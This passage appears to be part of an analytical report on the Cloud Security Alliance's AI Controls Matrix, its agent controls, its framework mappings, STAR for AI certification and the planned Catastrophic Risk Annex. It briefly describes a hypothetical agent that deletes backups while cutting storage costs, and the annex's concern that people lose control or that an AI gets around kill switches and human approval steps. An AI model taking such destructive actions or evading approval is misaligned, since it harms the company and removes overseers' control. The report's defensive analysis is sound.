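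The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", which has access to sensitive systems or data but can't recognize forged instructions. It makes sense to keep training the model to recognize them and also to remove that access. In the AICM, other controls cover access, and a company needs the same controls for agents.

### What about agents?

Burke and colleagues list agents among the orchestrated services and describe them as components that plan tasks, call other programs and process data. Their nine threats do not include an agent going beyond its instructions.

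The threat taxonomy has no category for an agent that causes harm because it has too much freedom. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its cloud storage bill, and the agent deletes the backups. Nobody attacked it, and no plugin was faulty. A security team could classify the incident as model failure, which includes operating errors, or as loss of governance if the company had a rule about backups. Neither label would help the team much, because restricting an agent requires different measures from fixing a hallucination or a broken server. The omission is understandable in a document from early 2024, when most companies were still worrying about chatbots.

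The matrix does better. AIS-11 reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." The guidance is more specific. A company should limit each agent according to its role, the sensitivity of the data and whether it is working in a test system or a live one, then attack those limits to see if they hold. CSA also suggests planting decoys that set off an alarm when an agent goes beyond its limits. The guidance is for all five roles, including the customer, which makes sense because the customer often decides which accounts and folders an agent can reach.

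AIS-13 requires companies to run AI tools and plugins in sandboxes (isolated environments) so that a mistake or a break-in can't spread to critical systems. General access rules also apply. Open Security Architecture matches 11 AICM controls to the US requirement of least privilege, which gives each account only the access it needs. If the company in the example had applied that rule to its agent's account, the agent could not have deleted the backups.

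These controls work whether an attacker has fooled the agent or the agent has misjudged the job, which is a big advantage over AIS-15. They are weaker when the agent does the wrong thing with access it needs. An agent that manages a calendar must be able to cancel meetings, and a sandbox won't stop it from cancelling the wrong one. The output validation control could catch some of these cases, since it covers "unwanted behavior" and an agent's command to another program is a kind of output. But most of CSA's examples are of content, such as offensive or incomplete answers.

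Neither AIS-11 nor AIS-13 requires an agent to ask a person before taking an action that is hard to undo, though this is the obvious safeguard. A company that wants such a rule has to look for it in other domains, such as governance, or write its own. CSA cares about the principle, since Catteddu's five marks of a trustworthy AI service include being "controllable through meaningful human oversight", so it is odd that the list of threats has no entry for losing that control.

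CSA doesn't seem to have responded to this point directly. The closest thing to a reply is from Bregkou, who writes that the rapid adoption of agents will make AI harder to secure. He presents a new comparison between the AICM and AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. A company can use it to see which of its agent controls count towards both, but there is still no agreed name for what happened to the backups.

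## How does the matrix compare with NIST, ISO and EU texts, and who uses it?

A company that starts using the AICM has often done some of the work already, for example to get an ISO certificate or prepare for the EU AI Act. CSA has compared the matrix with five other texts so that such a company can see how much of its existing work counts toward the matrix.

### The gap counts

For version 1.1, CSA took each of the 247 AICM controls and graded how well another text covers it. No gap means that the other text has an equivalent, a partial gap means that it covers some of the control, and a full gap means that it has no counterpart. Bregkou gives the totals, along with a star rating for overall alignment:

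| Compared with | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | CSA's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) | 5 stars |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) | 4 stars |
| AIUC-1 | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) | 4 stars |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) | 3 stars |
| NIST AI RMF with AI 600-1 | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) | 2 stars |

BSI AIC4 is a German government catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services, and AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. NIST AI 600-1 applies the AI RMF to generative AI.

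The table's ISO row means that ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 59% of the AICM's controls, not that the AICM meets 59% of the ISO standard. Similarly, a city's health code could cover all ten items on a restaurant's hygiene checklist and still have 500 other rules that the restaurant was breaking. To learn how much of ISO/IEC 42001 the AICM covers, someone would have to look for each ISO requirement in the matrix. Bregkou gives no totals for that comparison.

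This mistake could be expensive under the EU AI Act, which bans some uses of AI outright, including certain kinds of social scoring. A company could run a banned system with excellent security. The 85 full gaps are AICM controls that go beyond the act, so the count doesn't include any legal duties that the AICM leaves out.

### Why is the NIST figure so low?

Bregkou calls the 45% full gap with NIST "expected and by design". NIST leaves infrastructure security to companion texts such as its SP 800-53 catalogue. The AICM has its own controls for data centres, encryption keys and business continuity, so those controls show up as gaps.

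That explains the 110 full gaps well, but not the 119 partial ones, which probably come from a difference in detail. For instance, NIST might ask an organization to track a risk where the AICM specifies a safeguard.

Open Security Architecture, an outside project, gives some support to CSA's explanation. Its *CSA AICM v1 / Coverage Analysis* maps the first version of the matrix to SP 800-53. For the AICM control on planning audits according to risk, it lists three NIST controls, then notes that the AICM also calls for the plan to cover AI risks such as model drift and biased training data. A company that follows SP 800-53 as well as the AI RMF should have fewer gaps than CSA's table suggests, but it would still have to add the parts about AI.

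### The star ratings

The star ratings reflect judgement as well as counts. AIUC-1 gets the same four stars as ISO/IEC 42001, although it fully covers fewer than half as many controls. Bregkou defends this by arguing that 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps are on subjects such as physical security and human resources, which it deliberately leaves to other schemes. Those schemes include ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, and SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a service provider's controls.

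The argument holds up fairly well. Without those 97 controls, AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of the remaining 150, or 47%. NIST also leaves out infrastructure on purpose, but excluding all 110 of its full gaps would only raise its figure to 18 out of 137, or 13%, so the order of the ratings is reasonable. CSA isn't a neutral judge of AIUC-1, though, because it is one of the standard's technical contributors (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

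The other seven full gaps are AI controls that AIUC-1 lacks. Bregkou names five of them:

- AIS-15, on prompt injection
- MDS-13, on saving model files safely
- a control on the relevance of training data
- a control on testing the response to AI incidents
- a control requiring a bill of materials, which lists the components of a service

AIUC-1 is a standard for agents, so it is odd that it has no equivalent of AIS-15. But it does require red-teaming (attacks by friendly testers) every quarter, so it may address prompt injection through testing instead of prescribing a defence. Since no known defence is reliable, a customer might learn more from the results of regular attacks than from knowing that a defence is in place.

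In the ISO row, CSA found only five AICM controls with no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001. This is harder to explain because most of the AICM is ordinary cloud security, while ISO/IEC 42001 is about managing AI and has only 38 controls in its main annex, according to Colby (2026), in *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*.

One possible reason for the difference is that CSA's mapping also refers to ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion, 27002. Reavis (2025) said in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* that controls from those standards might close partial gaps. Another possible reason is that CSA's graders counted a broad ISO clause, such as one on resources, as a partial match for a specific control on server rooms. Bregkou doesn't discuss the difference, so a company should treat the 59% as a rough figure.

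### Using the mapping to prepare for ISO certification

A company can use the mapping to avoid collecting the same evidence twice. If it already keeps logs of its AI system for the AICM, it can look up which ISO requirements those logs help meet. Reavis suggests using the mapping to spot gaps and add AI policies, logging, data quality and incident response to an existing security programme.

The audit firm Schellman gives more specific advice in *From Cloud Security to AI Assurance* (2025). It suggests that a company turn the mapping into a checklist for internal audits, hold a mock audit, and gather policies, logs and reports for each mapped control. Schellman sells ISO/IEC 42001 services, but the advice is sensible, and a company can follow it without hiring anyone.

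A company can't get the ISO certificate by completing the AICM. An accredited certification body has to audit the company's management system against the ISO standard, which, as Colby points out, puts more weight on leadership and governance than the AICM does. A company with flawless encryption could still fail the audit if its senior managers never reviewed how it governs AI.

The mapping is more useful to a company that already has the ISO certificate and wants to adopt the AICM. It can start with the five controls that have no ISO counterpart, then work through the 97 that have only a partial one. A company that uses the AICM and wants the ISO certificate doesn't get a list of the ISO requirements it has yet to meet.

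### How reliable are mappings like these?

Nobody outside CSA seems to have published a check of the ISO mapping. The closest work is a guest post on CSA's blog about a different comparison, *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026). Voicu used a language model to sort 20 AICM controls into the categories of FAIR-CAM, a scheme that groups controls by how they reduce risk. One category might cover controls that prevent losses, and another might cover controls that help people make decisions.

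Voicu argues that simple accuracy is a poor way to judge such work. If 60% of controls belong in one category, a program that always picks that category will be right 60% of the time without understanding anything. Voicu uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 85% of controls but would agree on 75% by chance, kappa is 0.10 / 0.25, or only 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement.

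The model agreed closely with a human expert on the basic comparison (kappa 0.847) and never invented a category. A higher figure of 0.924 is less impressive because it comes from four raters, three of which were runs of the same model.

The model did worse on the other tests. Voicu wrote eight pairs of controls that used similar words but did different jobs, such as assessing a threat and resisting it, and the model distinguished only three pairs. Rewording a control without changing its meaning altered the result about a fifth of the time. Voicu also built a second mapping using the CIS Controls, another published list, as an intermediate step, and the model's results matched it on only seven of 11 controls.

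This is a small demonstration, with 20 controls and one human expert. It shows how much judgement goes into matching one list to another, but not that CSA's own mappings are wrong or that CSA used a language model to make them. Bregkou doesn't report how often CSA's graders agreed with each other, and a second team might well get a number other than 145 for ISO. According to Voicu, a well-chosen sample of 20 to 30 controls is enough to measure agreement, so CSA could do this with fairly little work.

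### STAR for AI

A company can use the mappings for its own planning, and STAR for AI to show customers what it has done. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched STAR for AI on 23 October 2025 as an extension of its older registry for cloud services. It is meant to let a supplier publish one set of answers that customers can read instead of each sending a questionnaire.

At Level 1, a company fills in the AI-CAIQ and publishes it, and no outside auditor checks the answers. The company can also submit them to Valid-AI-ted, CSA's AI tool for scoring questionnaires, and display a badge if it passes. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says the badge shows that a self-assessment met its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity".

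Those benchmarks mostly concern the quality of the answers. A tool that reads a questionnaire can flag a vague answer about encryption, but it can't verify that the company encrypts its files. When CSA introduced the cloud version of the tool, members could resubmit as often as they liked and other companies up to ten times, according to Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025). Each time, they got a private report with a score for every question. These reports are a good way to help companies improve, but some may only improve their wording.

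Level 2 has changed a lot in its first year. When it opened in November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AI-CAIQ that had passed Valid-AI-ted. An outside auditor examined the company's management system for the certificate, and the Valid-AI-ted software scored its answers about the AICM. No independent party had to check whether the 243 controls were in place. Reavis had called this version "provisional" when he announced it, but the word doesn't appear in CSA's launch announcement.

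In March 2026, CSA published rules for certification bodies and Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026), which has a scale for scoring how maturely a company manages its AICM controls. The new version of Level 2 followed in November. Catugal (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level*, describes three certification routes and a separate one for companies with SOC 2 reports:

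| Level | What the company needs | Who checks the AICM controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A completed AI-CAIQ | The company itself |
| Level 1 with badge | An AI-CAIQ that passes Valid-AI-ted | The company, with software scoring its answers |
| Level 2, November 2025 | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AI-CAIQ that passes Valid-AI-ted | The company, with software scoring its answers |
| Level 2 certification, November 2026 | An audit against ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or both, extended to the AICM, and an AI-CAIQ that passes Valid-AI-ted | A certification body |
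| Level 2 attestation, November 2026 | A SOC 2 examination extended to AI controls, and an AI-CAIQ that passes Valid-AI-ted | An independent auditor |

The new version is much stronger. In the SOC 2 route, the auditor checks both how the controls are designed and whether they work in practice. But "Level 2" now covers several checks, and a company can take the ISO/IEC 27001 route without a certified AI management system. A customer who sees the label would need to ask which route the supplier took, and when.

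Since June 2026, companies on the registry have also been able to display an AIUC-1 certificate, which is separate from the two levels. The company behind the standard, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also insures AI agents. It therefore has a financial reason to want the tests to find problems, but also a reason to want many certified customers.

### Who has adopted it?

The whole STAR Registry had more than 3,400 assessments in May 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026). That figure includes the cloud assessments CSA has collected for years, so it is weak evidence of how widely the AICM is used. CSA's main pages on the programme give no separate total for AI.

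The known participants include both very large companies and small ones. Security Boulevard lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk as early participants. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first two companies at Level 2, under the 2025 rules. The security company Andesite (2025) announced that it was the third. Its press release is dated January 2025, before STAR for AI existed, so the year is presumably a misprint for 2026. If so, Level 2 gained one company in its first two months.

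Level 1 has attracted smaller firms. Breakout Learning, an education company, announced a listing. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Critical AI* (2026) shows an entry for an Australian software provider, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Responsible AI Solutions Pte. Ltd* (2026) shows that a Singapore start-up selling AI governance software joined in August.

Security Boulevard complained that companies selling security for AI agents were "conspicuously absent", even though they sell the kinds of protection that CSA's controls call for. This was slightly overstated, because Cloud Security Alliance's *ClawSecure Security Platform* (2026), an entry for such a product, dates from March, two months before the article. But the entry is only one self-assessment, so it does little to answer the complaint.

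The registry also omits companies that use the AICM privately. A bank might choose its controls from the matrix or send the AI-CAIQ to its suppliers without telling CSA. Actual use is probably wider than the registry shows, but there is no good public estimate of it.

### Reception and criticism

Reviews of the matrix have been favorable, but few reviewers have tested it. Virtualization Review mostly repeated CSA's own presentation, though it rightly noted that the questionnaire, audit guidance and mappings matter more than the four controls added in version 1.1. Security Boulevard reported that the AICM won a 2026 CSO Award, a prize from the security trade press.

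The practitioner newsletter Resilient Cyber went through the spreadsheet's tabs in a review. The review praised CSA for building on existing standards and making the matrix free, and called it "robust and coherent". It also mentioned that no regulation requires companies to use the matrix.

Audit firms, which stand to gain business from the matrix, are enthusiastic about it. Schellman lists seven benefits of the ISO mapping and no drawbacks, and invites readers to contact the firm. Coalfire's *Preparing for STAR Attestation in AI* promotes the firm's help with every stage of the process. Colby, of the audit firm Linford & Co, is more balanced. She describes the AICM as more detailed and technical than ISO/IEC 42001, and leaves the choice to a company's management and customers. Her August advice that Level 2 requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is now out of date.

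None of these reviewers gives evidence on whether companies that adopt the AICM suffer fewer security incidents. That would be hard to study, because companies that volunteer for an audit probably had better security to begin with.

The reviews also contain little information on how much money and work the matrix requires. The matrix is free, but a small firm still has to answer 320 questions and, for Level 2, pay an auditor. In response, CSA lets companies choose the controls that fit their role and offers a step-by-step guide, *Zero-to-Hero* (2026). The start-ups on the registry show that a small firm can manage Level 1, but not how many hours it took or whether it won them any customers.

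Overlap is another problem, since a supplier might face requests for an ISO certificate, a SOC 2 report, AIUC-1 and STAR for AI. CSA says companies can reuse evidence through the mappings and extend an audit they already have. This reduces the extra work, but a company with all four still has to keep four sets of paperwork current.

### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

CSA itself says in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) that many existing controls are "too abstract to validate", too static to capture what a system does while it is running, and too narrow for failures that spread. It was writing about risk frameworks in general, but the AICM's one-line control on boundaries for agents fits the first description.

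The annex, which CSA announced on 29 April 2026, will extend the AICM to disasters such as people losing control of an AI system. CSA plans to identify the AICM controls that already help, write new ones to fill gaps, and specify what evidence an auditor should ask for. It wants auditors to test whether a kill switch works under pressure, whether a company can undo an agent's actions, and whether anyone can bypass a human approval step. This would be a real improvement, because the AICM's main controls on agents don't include human approval.

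Some of these tests are fairly simple. For example, an auditor can press the kill switch and see whether the agent stops. It is much harder to show that nobody, including the AI system itself, can get around an approval step, because each failed attempt rules out only one method.

Catteddu and John Yeoh, CSA's chief scientific officer, lead the project. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* page, specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security are writing the controls and trying to find weaknesses in them. The April plan scheduled this work for June to September 2026, followed by three months on test methods. The project page now gives the writing stage as 2026–2027, so the schedule has at least loosened. In August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) still described the controls as future work. Trial audits with real organizations are due in 2027,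 and CSA aims to publish the finished annex that December.
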